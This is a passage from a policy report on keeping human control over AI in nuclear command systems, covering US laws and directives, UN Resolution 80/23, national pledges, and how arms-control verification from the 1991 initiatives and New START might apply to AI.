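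Congress has written firmer nuclear rules. It prohibits the government from cutting the number of deployed intercontinental missiles below 400 or lowering their alert level (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, *Summary*, 2026). Officials can tell exactly what would breach that rule, whereas lawyers could disagree for a long time about whether an AI tool had compromised the "integrity" of a safeguard.

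### Directive 3000.09

Defense Department Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023, governs autonomy in weapons and requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite an analyst at the Congressional Research Service who explains that this does not require manual control. For example, a person might study the surroundings and decide to deploy a weapon that then operates by itself. The standard is therefore looser than requiring a human in the loop.

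The directive's main safeguard is a review in which three senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development. A slightly different group of three must approve it again before the military uses it. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for an urgent military need.

A nuclear-armed drone that picked its own targets would fit the definition of an autonomous weapon. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, told ChinaTalk that no American nuclear delivery system can do this, so for now the directive has little to govern in the nuclear forces. Software that analyses warnings or proposes targets is not itself a weapon, and the directive's review would not normally cover it. McGuire would support a firm ban on fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, because they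 might add little to what missiles and crewed systems can already do.

Congress has gradually learned more about how the department applies the directive. The 2024 act requires a briefing within 30 days of any change to it, and the 2025 act requires yearly reports until the end of 2029 on lethal autonomous weapons that the department has approved or deployed. Under section 1061 of the 2026 act, the department must notify the defence committees of a waiver within 30 days and explain the reason and expected duration. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues found that the rule does not require anyone to tell Congress when a waiver runs past its expected end.

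In NSPM-11, President Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by early September 2026, and to review it every year after that. The secretary can change it without a vote in Congress but has to brief the committees afterwards.

### More AI rules and a smaller testing office

The 2026 act, signed in December 2025, contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. None of the notable ones that Basumallik and colleagues analyse bans nuclear launch by AI. One requires the department to set up a committee of senior officials by 1 April 2026 to prepare for very advanced AI. A report due by 31 January 2027 must propose ways to maintain appropriate human decision-making. By the end of June 2026, there was no public sign that the department had set up the committee.

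Another provision, section 1533, requires a standard way to assess the AI models that the department uses. The method is due in June 2027 and the assessments of major systems in January 2028. Congress defined a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department, so a model that helped a few dozen officers at a warning centre might not qualify. Basumallik and colleagues make the more general criticism that the systems with the highest stakes may have very few users. For nuclear command, a threshold based on the consequences of an error would make more sense.

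In a strategy memorandum issued on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Defense Department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what people intend. The memorandum concerns military AI in general, and the four surety standards for nuclear weapons still apply. The people who decide whether a planning tool is ready for use therefore work under both the memorandum and the standards.

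The department has also weakened one of its more independent checks. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, examines whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half, and the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

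### The drafts for 2027

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed, in its draft of the 2027 defence act, that that office also check whether autonomous weapons work as intended against enemies who adapt. The draft would write the directive's review into law. Under its requirements for human judgement, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and the system would have to keep records of how it selected its targets. The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which would be useful to an inspector of nuclear AI if it covered warning and planning software too.

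The nuclear provision would prohibit anyone from using AI or autonomy for a "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) quotes the looser standard for other lethal force, which would be unlawful only "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The committee's Republican majority accepted this language from a bill by two Democrats, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026). That bill would amend title 10, the permanent code of military law. The committee approved the whole defence bill 18 to 9.

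The draft ban would cover only the decision to launch. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, so a model could build the list of targets as long as a person decided to launch. Vaddi described a related case, about thirty years in the future, in which a president approves "option 1A" and autonomous systems already in the region strike their targets without further approval. A court or an auditor would have to decide whether the president had made one decision or several.

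Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence* summarises another Senate proposal, which would bar the department from using AI "to execute the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon. This wording might forbid a program that only transmitted the president's order, which the committee's ban on machine decisions probably would not. Neither version mentions the analysis that persuades a president to act.

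The House committee's draft was less specific. It would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures to identify the commanders responsible for authorising, supervising and stopping the use of force. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a later text, was still a bill on 8 December 2026. The launch ban was therefore not yet law, and section 1638 remained the main statutory provision on AI and human control of nuclear weapons.

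### Who checks, and what happens after a breach

The table compares the instruments, including the two that had not become law.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Who can change it | Who checks compliance | Required reports | Result of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 posture sentence | Policy of the previous administration; no new review has replaced it | The president | The executive branch | None | Political criticism |
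| 2024 framework | Doubtful since NSPM-11 | The president | Agencies' own AI officials | None to Congress by statute | Internal discipline |
| 2023 bill | Lapsed | Congress could revive it | Congress's auditors, through control of spending | None specific to AI | Unlawful spending |
| Section 1638 | In force as a statement of policy | Congress and the president | Nobody named | None | None specified |
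| Directive 3000.09 | In force; update ordered in June 2026 | The defence secretary | Senior Pentagon reviewers | Changes, waivers and yearly approvals, to Congress | Internal discipline |
| Senate draft for 2027 | Proposed | Congress and the president | The testing office, for autonomous weapons | A central record of failures and near misses | An unlawful act by the department |

Breaking spending limits has the clearest consequences. In 2014 the Defense Department exchanged five Guantánamo detainees for a captured American soldier without giving Congress the 30 days' notice required by law. The Government Accountability Office concluded that the department had broken a spending restriction and therefore the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money that Congress has not made available. Officials who violate the act can lose their jobs or face criminal charges. But the office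 reported its finding nearly three months after the exchange and could not undo it.

A penalty imposed after a nuclear launch would be useless. A spending limit would have to work years earlier, when an official asked a lawyer whether the department could pay to connect an AI model to the launch system. This is a good argument for banning the funding rather than only the act, since contracts and budgets leave records that auditors can examine in peacetime.

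Congress can also set a penalty for failing to deliver a report. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the same Senate draft would cut the Air Force secretary's travel budget by 15 per cent until Congress received a strategy for maintaining the Minuteman III missile. The committees could set a similar penalty for failing to deliver a yearly list of AI components in nuclear command. They already receive a report every two years on plans for nuclear weapons and their command system, and could require it to include the list. The Senate draft would extend that report to 2033 and add material on the workforce and budget.

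### Does a law bind more than a pledge?

The best argument for legislation is that it is harder to undo than policy. A president can abandon a policy quickly, but repealing a statute takes a majority in both houses and usually the president's signature. Section 1638 is still law after the change of administration in 2025, while the new administration, which did not write the 2022 sentence or the 2024 framework, can drop either. A clear prohibition would also give officers and contractors a firm reason to refuse to build a forbidden system.

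Guerra calls a law on human oversight "essential but insufficient". She argues it could also build confidence with China, whose government had made talks conditional on American concessions over Taiwan. Congress could pass the law without China's agreement and strengthen the two presidents' 2024 statement. She would add research on AI safety and joint systems for the two countries to notify each other of missile launches.

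Secrecy makes such a law hard to enforce. Vaddi observes that each military closely guards how it integrates AI, so campaigners and journalists would rarely learn of a breach, and those who did might struggle to persuade a court to hear the case. Enforcement would fall mostly to a few members of Congress and staff with the right clearances, but section 1638 doesn't require anyone to tell them anything. The waiver rule in section 1061 is a better model. If the department had to notify the committees within 30 days of connecting an AI model to a warning or planning system, with the sensitive details in an annex, the committees would at least know what to ask about.

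Legislation is less useful to foreign governments. Chinese officials could read an American ban and would notice if Congress repealed it, which they couldn't do with a private assurance. But they would have no right to check the results, as with the yearly cyberattack assessment of NC3.

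## The 2025 UN resolution and the pledges before it

Foreign governments cannot make American law, so those worried about AI in nuclear command have mostly had to rely on public promises. Between 2022 and 2024, four of the nine nuclear-armed states promised to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly called for human control over all nuclear command systems, but none of the nine voted in favour.

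### The promises of 2022 to 2024

In July 2022 France, the United Kingdom and the United States published a paper on responsible practices, written for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The treaty, in force since 1970, requires five recognised nuclear powers to pursue disarmament and all other members to give up nuclear weapons. The three governments promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The American posture review used nearly the same words three months later. Both promises should cover the officers who check a warning as well as the leader who acts on it.

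In February 2023 the United States included the sentence on human control over nuclear weapons use in its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a voluntary list of good practices open to any government. The revised version, published that November, omitted the sentence without explanation. The United States probably wanted as many signatures as possible, and most of the governments it approached had no nuclear weapons. Some of them want to ban all nuclear use, and the sentence would have required them to endorse a rule for deciding on such use. More than 50 governments have endorsed the shorter declaration, but Russia and China have not.

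The 2022 wording on nuclear decisions reappeared in September 2024 at the Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), part of a series that began in The Hague in February 2023. About 60 governments endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that used the wording and added that it was without prejudice to the goal of a world free of nuclear weapons. The addition suggests that some governments had objected to the original because it lacked this caveat. China did not endorse the blueprint, and the hosts had not invited Russia. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final document. The United States and China declined to sign.

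On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". This added a Chinese commitment, but it covers less than the 2022 pledge. Under it, software could produce the warning and rank the possible responses, as long as a person made the final choice. Neither government's account of the meeting defined control or provided a way to verify it.

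Russia has made no comparable promise about AI. Its published doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president but does not specify what part software may play in that decision. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership had been killed. According to people who worked on it, leaders would switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions and it lost contact with the high command, a small crew in a bunker could order the launch. Russia could describe this as human control, but other governments might object that the leaders had given their approval without knowing what it would be used for.

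### Resolution 80/23, paragraph by paragraph

Mexico began consulting other governments on a draft resolution in July 2025. Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta joined it as sponsors, according to the UN record of the draft, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The adopted text, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has nine introductory paragraphs and four operative ones.

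The introduction begins by describing the elimination of nuclear weapons as the only absolute guarantee against their use, with the caveat that measures to reduce risk are no substitute for disarmament. Two paragraphs then set out the dangers of AI, which could weaken human control, distort the information that leaders receive and leave them less time. It could also malfunction, be hacked or produce false outputs, and any of these might lead to accidental or unauthorised use. The next two paragraphs take note of the American–Chinese affirmation and of the British and French policy, and urge other states to make similar declarations. The last paragraph raises the possibility that AI could help to verify disarmament.

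Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on the paragraph about technical failures. Its delegate objected that the paragraph mixed general digital risks with AI-specific ones and might imply that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting*, 2025). The criticism is fair, since the failure of a cheap chip, without any AI, caused a screen to show 200 nonexistent missiles in 1980.

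In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they contain AI. The demand applies to the systems and not only to the final decision, so it should cover a model that sorts satellite warnings. The resolution doesn't define "control" or "oversight", so an officer who can switch a model off might count as overseeing it, even if the officer can't tell when it is wrong.

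In the second paragraph, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon states to adopt and publish policies affirming that AI-enabled command systems will stay under human control and will not start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. It also urges them to put these policies into operation, which in practice would mean turning them into orders, designs and training. It asks the states to inform "relevant forums" voluntarily about what they have done, without prejudice to their national security.

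Each part of this request contains a loophole. It is addressed to states that have "not yet done so", and Britain, France and the United States could reply that they already have a policy. In the NPT, "nuclear-weapon state" means a state that tested a nuclear device before 1967, so Israel, Pakistan or North Korea could argue that the paragraph does not apply to them. A government can also withhold whatever it considers sensitive.

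The third paragraph calls for common understandings and confidence-building measures, worked out in existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings. Mexico, introducing the draft, told delegates that it would create no new process and cost the UN nothing, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). The lack of cost may have made the draft easier to support, as at the same session the United States voted against a group of experts on verifying disarmament, citing the expense. Switzerland complained that the resolution was not concrete enough about how the follow-up work should proceed. The fourth paragraph put the subject on the provisional agenda for the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026.

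The resolution does not bind anyone under international law, despite the strong word "demands". The UN Charter lets the General Assembly make recommendations on disarmament, but reserves binding decisions on security for the Security Council, where all five recognised nuclear powers have a veto. Assembly resolutions can help create customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they believe they must, but this one is unlikely to do so. In 1996 the International Court of Justice found that earlier resolutions against nuclear weapons did not establish such a belief, because many states had voted against them or abstained. No state with nuclear weapons supported the 2025 resolution.

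### What a government could report

A government could satisfy the second paragraph with a single sentence repeating its pledge. A more useful report might run to a few pages and cover:

- what the state counts as AI and as part of its nuclear command system, and whether the definition includes intelligence tools that feed into it;
- tasks that software may not perform, such as raising the alert level or composing a launch order before a person has decided to send one;
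- what an officer must look at before passing on a warning that an AI model has helped to produce;
- which body inspects these arrangements, under what law, and to whom it reports;
- how many inspections and exercises took place, and in how many of them people failed to make the required check.

An entry, with invented details, might read: "Software may label objects tracked by radar, but a duty officer must examine the original data from a second sensor before calling a warning conference. Inspectors tested this 14 times during the year, and in two of the tests the officer relied on the label alone. The service has since changed the display so the original data appear first." Such an entry would not help an enemy fool the radar, and it would give other governments a more specific claim to question than a promise of human control.

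France could write much of such a report from its published decree on government control of the deterrent. Other states may be less willing. The day before the committee vote, in a debate on a different resolution, China's delegate said that governments should adopt transparency measures voluntarily and according to their own conditions, and opposed turning them into uniform standards. A few days later, New Zealand's delegate said that nuclear powers had become more willing to discuss transparency but had not yet provided new kinds of information. Readers would also need a way to check a report, and the resolution does not provide one.

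### Who opposed the resolution, and why

The First Committee, where the General Assembly's members deal with disarmament, approved the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter from the campaign group Reaching Critical Will, lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The Central African Republic joined the opponents in that vote, and the other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained. Twenty-two of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

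Russia urged other delegations to vote no. Its delegate argued that AI in nuclear command was inseparable from the wider military balance, and that states with nuclear weapons should be the main ones to discuss such a sensitive subject. He also called the resolution premature because governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" meant, which he said would make any commitment speculative and open to different interpretations.

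Russia's point about definitions is a good one, and India made it too, but the resolution's third paragraph asks governments to develop the common understandings that Russia found missing. Governments may not need to wait for the technology to settle, either. Perry World House argues that the speed of AI development matters less than how fast armed forces can absorb it, and that they absorb it slowly enough for an agreement made now to stay relevant for years. It adds that commercial developers have already published some of their standards and testing practices, so an agreement could refer to them without exposing a secret programme.

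After the committee vote, Britain, France and the United States jointly objected that the resolution does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI (France's *Explanation of vote*, 2025). The resolution mentions that AI might help verify disarmament, but not that it might make nuclear command safer, for example by recognising a faulty sensor. Still, the resolution would not prevent a government from using AI for that purpose, provided people kept control of the system.

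RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, suggests another explanation, which is that the nuclear powers wanted to guard against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. The three Western governments were alert to this possibility elsewhere in the same statement, where they denied that the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for its members, had contributed in any way to customary law.

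The three governments also restated their 2022 promise, including the part about informing decisions. The United States repeated a commitment under President Trump that it had first made under President Biden. The restatement has no more domestic legal force than the original, but it weakens any argument that the promise ended with the previous administration.

The US government also objected to UN work on military AI more broadly. It voted against a companion resolution on AI in the military domain, which passed the Assembly by 167 votes to 5, although Washington had supported a similar text in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American warning that the resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". France and Britain did not oppose the companion resolution, so they seem to have objected specifically to the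 nuclear text.

Most of the states that abstained were closer to the resolution than their votes suggest. Japan thought the risks and opportunities needed a better balance, and offered to keep talking to Mexico. RSIS reports that Pakistan argued the text left out dangers beyond command systems and overlooked differences in how states run those systems and disclose information about them. RSIS describes China's reasons as similar to those of the other nuclear powers. India did not want to stigmatise a whole technology, and believed that AI could improve nuclear command. But in explaining why India would not support the resolution, its delegate told the committee that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, which is much the kind of declaration the resolution asks for.

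Some supporters had wanted more from the resolution. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up a considerable part of its original ambition in search of agreement, only for the nuclear powers to "turn their back" anyway. Australia, an American ally without nuclear weapons, voted in favour but would have liked more on AI's opportunities. It thought the resolution would signal that other countries expected human control and openness about nuclear policy.

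The commitments now on record differ most over software that informs a leader without making the decision.

| Commitment | Who made it | What people must control | Would it cover an AI-produced warning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 statement, restated in 2025 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Yes, if the warning counts as critical |
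| Seoul blueprint, 2024 | About 60 governments, not including China or Russia | The same | Yes, on the same condition |
| Biden–Xi affirmation, 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Indian statement, 2025 | India | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | UN General Assembly, without the vote of any nuclear-armed state | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Yes, if the software is part of such a system |

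### After the vote

The resolution seems to have had little effect on national policies so far. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Observer Research Foundation, reviewed governments' positions four months later. For the United States, China, Britain and France, it cites only the affirmations that the resolution had already noted. The Indian think tank sees little sign that India will automate its nuclear command in the next few years, because politicians firmly control the weapons. It also wants India to keep up with its rivals, and warns against holding too rigidly to India's principles.

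The use of AI around nuclear forces has continued to grow. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the commander of US Strategic Command, who said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, for analysing and interpreting large streams of data. This use does not break the American promise, since people may still check the results. Kimball worries that faster processing could reduce human oversight of both a decision and the plans behind it. If officers prepared the options years earlier with software they did not fully examine, a president choosing among them would have less control than the pledges imply.

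The NPT review conference in spring 2026 was an obvious place to take up the resolution's request for reports. All five recognised nuclear powers belong to the treaty, and its members could have agreed on what the reports should contain and when they were due. But the conference works by consensus, so a few objections can block an outcome. According to Perry World House, the chair cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, but members still could not agree. It was the third review conference in a row to end without agreement, after those of 2015 and 2022.

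Despite the failure, any government could still submit its own report. Even a success would not have covered every nuclear-armed state, because India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. The General Assembly includes all nine nuclear-armed states, which is one reason to continue the discussion there. The subject was on the provisional agenda for autumn 2026, but it is unclear whether the Assembly has voted on a new text.

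It is also unclear how far American and Chinese officials, or the five recognised nuclear powers together, have pursued the subject since the Lima meeting, but they do not appear to have reached a formal agreement. Perry World House wrote in 2026 that governments had found it fairly easy to disown the idea of an algorithm launching a nuclear weapon, but had not formally committed to renouncing it. The centre was then starting a project to identify measures that Beijing and various leaders in Washington might accept.

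### Does human control make nuclear weapons more acceptable?

A promise of human control is awkward for a government that considers any use of nuclear weapons unlawful, because readers may infer that a person, unlike a machine, can properly decide to destroy a city. They could draw the same inference from the title of the 2022 paper, which referred to "responsible practices" for nuclear powers. In 2025, New Zealand's delegate made a similar complaint about another resolution, saying that its reference to "irresponsible nuclear rhetoric" suggested that some nuclear rhetoric was responsible.

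In its written explanation of its vote, Zimbabwe (2025) denied that its support for the resolution gave anyone permission to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. It said it was demanding total human control until states had eliminated them. Iran, which also voted in favour, stressed that reducing risk could not replace disarmament.

The objection is also practical. A pledge of human control requires a nuclear power to give up very little, because no government wants to hand the decision to a computer. A government may still present the pledge as progress while it enlarges its arsenal. France restated its pledge in October 2025, and in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced plans for more nuclear weapons, which the pledge does not rule out.

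Supporters of the resolution reply that risk reduction need not wait for disarmament. The nine nuclear-armed states are unlikely to give up their weapons soon, and an accidental war would kill people in countries that have never had nuclear weapons. The resolution's wording addresses the objection by limiting its demand to the period "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons".

The list of sponsors is the best evidence that the two aims are compatible. All six had joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons, and Austria and Mexico had helped lead the campaign for it. Kazakhstan and Kiribati still live with the effects of other countries' nuclear tests. These governments have little interest in making nuclear weapons respectable, and judged that demanding human control would not do so.

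The reply is less convincing when applied to the 2022 wording, which the nuclear powers wrote for themselves and which contains no commitment to disarm. A non-nuclear state asked to endorse that wording could reasonably insist on the clause added in Seoul. It could also ask the nuclear powers to do something in return that they would not otherwise have done, such as issue a yearly report that includes the number of failed checks.

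## How states could check one another, judged by the 1991 pledges and New START

Other governments would still have to decide whether to believe a yearly report on failed checks. Washington and Moscow have faced the same problem with nuclear weapons and tried two approaches. In 1991 and 1992 they promised deep cuts without a treaty or inspectors. Under New START, a treaty in force from 2011 to 2026, each could inspect the other's nuclear sites up to 18 times a year.

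### Promises without inspectors

On 27 September 1991 President George H.W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, take tactical nuclear weapons off its ships and stand down its bombers. Tactical weapons are mostly meant for use on the battlefield or at sea. Bush made these pledges without waiting for the Soviet Union to agree, but challenged it to take similar steps. Mikhail Gorbachev replied with his own list on 5 October. Bush added more cuts the following January, and Boris Yeltsin answered for Russia a day later. These promises became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

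The 1991 pledges produced their first results within hours. Koch (2012), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, describes bomber crews in North Dakota starting their engines the next morning and taxiing away from the alert area. Crews did the same at all 11 Strategic Air Command bases, and by that evening, for the first time in over 30 years, no American bomber was on alert. By comparison, the first START treaty, which the two presidents had signed in July, took nine years to negotiate.

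In a policy brief with the same title, Koch notes that the American stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the largest numerical cut the country has made in so short a time. Some of those weapons would probably have gone anyway as the Cold War ended. Koch is also not a neutral judge. *25 Years Ago Today a President Changed Nuclear Policy Forever* (Young, 2016) mentions that she directed arms control policy on Bush's National Security Council. But it is hard to see how negotiators could have achieved as much by 1994.

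According to Corin's *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, Yeltsin reaffirmed and somewhat expanded Gorbachev's promises. He undertook, for example, to destroy a third of Russia's sea-based tactical warheads and half of those for anti-aircraft missiles. Doubts about the pledges came later. Washington and Moscow had never exchanged starting totals, so outsiders could not work out how many warheads a third represented.

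The U.S. State Department (2023) still covered the 1991 pledges alongside the treaties in its yearly compliance report. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* reported that the department had judged about a year earlier that Russia was keeping the pledges. A commentary in The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, accused Russia of breaking them and the State Department of keeping quiet about it. Neither side can prove its case in public because there is no agreed count of the weapons and no right to inspect them.

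Some of the 1991 pledges were much easier to check than others. A satellite can photograph an empty alert area, but it cannot count the warheads inside a storage bunker. Checking an AI model in a command centre is more like counting those warheads, because a satellite cannot see it.

### Counting warheads under New START

New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Twice a year, each declared what weapons it had and where they were, and it notified the other of any changes in between. Every missile and heavy bomber had its own identifying number. Inspectors could check the declarations 18 times a year, ten times at bases with deployed weapons and eight times at places such as storage and repair sites.

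At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each deployed missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts opened its nose to let them count the objects inside. The hosts could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. If the hosts said an object was not nuclear, the inspectors could hold a radiation detector to it.

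One missile is a small sample, but the hosts did not know which one the inspectors would pick. If a country had secretly put an extra warhead on a tenth of its missiles, inspectors would have a 10 per cent chance of finding one in a single count and a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one in ten counts. Only a quite reckless government would accept those odds year after year.

The inspections seem to have worked while they lasted. In 2020 the US government found both countries in full compliance, the Federation of American Scientists reported. That spring the two sides paused inspections because of the pandemic and never resumed them. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* records that they still agreed to extend the treaty without conditions for five years from February 2021.

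In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from New START inspections, complaining that Russian inspectors did not have equal access. It then called off a November meeting of the commission that handled disputes, according to the Arms Control Association, and the United States reported that it could no longer certify Russian compliance. In February 2023 Russia suspended its part in what the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* calls the treaty's transparency process, but said it would still respect the treaty's limits. Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms* quotes an American report that the United States had lost "critical tools" for checking whether Russia did so. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, almost six years after the last inspection.

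New START's legal obligation did not keep inspectors on the bases, but it made their absence informative. Russia had to refuse access it had promised, so the Americans knew the date from which they should be less confident. The 1991 pledges could not provide this signal because they granted no access that could be withdrawn.

### Enough access to catch a cheat, but no more

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating only partly explains the rarity of arms control, because a government could remove that fear by letting the other side look wherever it liked. Governments usually refuse because inspectors who can see enough to catch cheating may also see things that would help their own side in a war. Monitors therefore need enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that what they learn seriously endangers the country they are inspecting,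 and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships without any inspections. Battleships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear about a new one. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain objected to inspectors partly because they would have seen how few military supplies it had, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped relying on Britain's promise to help defend it.

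Inspectors looking for banned weapons in Iraq in the 1990s needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security service that had hidden the weapons programmes and also protected him. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing visits, which senior American officials took as evidence of hidden weapons. A country that refused to open its missile-warning centre could easily be misunderstood in the same way.

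The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, for which inspectors used neutron readings, shows that negotiators can sometimes find ways to check compliance without exposing secrets. The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors walking round its own factories on those terms. The two sides settled on narrower access. At one missile plant, for example, instead of opening the factory to inspectors, they agreed on a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type, without revealing the details of permitted ones.

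### Why a model is harder to check than a missile

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison note, among other differences, that AI is digital and difficult to detect. Overhead images of a command centre would not show whether it contains a trained model.

The largest AI models leave physical traces that monitors could look for, because they need data centres with thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 ways of using hardware to monitor, verify or limit AI. The ones a treaty would most need, such as meters built into chips, are the least developed. Even good meters would miss much of what matters in nuclear command. Engineers might use a few ordinary machines to train a program that sorts radar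 tracks, and the electricity used would not stand out from the rest of the building's consumption.

Software is also dual-use, with both civilian and military applications. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that governments want to restrain a military technology without giving up its civilian benefits. Negotiators in the 1920s could not find a way to limit bombers without also limiting airliners. A language model that summarises supply reports for an army could summarise missile warnings the next day if given different instructions and a new data connection.

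A technician can also copy a model in minutes, delete it before a visit and restore it afterwards. Coe and Vaynman's mathematics shows how much this speed matters. Leaving out a small adjustment for delay, their condition for an agreement that relies on each side's own intelligence, without inspectors, is:

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the benefit of the agreement, which a cheating state loses if it is caught. G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

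With invented values of 10 for S, 50 for G and 1 for k, the agreement holds at a λ of 0.1 as long as the other side can detect at least one cheating attempt in three. If cheating becomes twice as quick, so that λ is 0.2, the other side has to detect at least seven in eight. Coe and Vaynman also assume that everyone finds out as soon as a new weapon is ready. A government that quietly added AI to its command system might never be found out, so the share of attempts the other side must detect could be even higher.

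Inspectors could help states check one another, but a rival with a copy of a warning model could keep testing it until it found a missile path that the model missed. Knowing of such a flaw may itself be dangerous. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes wargames that Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran with officers, officials and academics. Many players who knew of a cyber weakness in their opponent's nuclear command system chose to exploit it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with the means to exploit such a weakness went on to launch a nuclear attack.

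### What governments could show one another

Suppose a government has promised that an officer will always look at original data from a second sensor before passing on an AI-assisted warning, and its rival wants to know whether the promise is being kept. The options below run roughly from least to most intrusive.

Published policies tell a rival exactly what a state has promised, which is more than it knows now. The rival can also look for budgets, contracts and officers' speeches that contradict the policy. This works better on the United States, which publishes a lot, than on Russia or China. Su and colleagues suggest national declarations on AI and nuclear weapons, perhaps endorsed by the UN Security Council. An endorsement would add prestige but wouldn't provide evidence that a state was keeping its promise.

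After a fail-safe review, a government could publish a summary of how often inspectors tested the rule and how often officers broke it. A rival cannot audit these figures, but it may be able to compare them with what it saw. If the summary left out an alert that foreign satellites had noticed, such as the one in June 1980 when bombers started their engines, readers would have reason to distrust the rest of it.

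Two governments could agree on a shared test standard and each apply it at home. They might plant false alerts in ordinary exercises and count how often the officer failed to check a second sensor. An agreed method would stop either government from making a weak test sound impressive. For example, 20 planted alerts without a failure would only show, with 95 per cent confidence, that officers skip the check less than about 14 per cent of the time. Showing a rate below 1 per cent would take about 300 alerts without a failure.

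Sharing the technology itself is harder. According to Hatz, Ding studied American cooperation with Russia and China over nuclear safety and found that sharing complex systems requires close technical contact and a lot of trust, because each side risks revealing secrets. Sharing a test method reveals much less than sharing the sensor data or the model.

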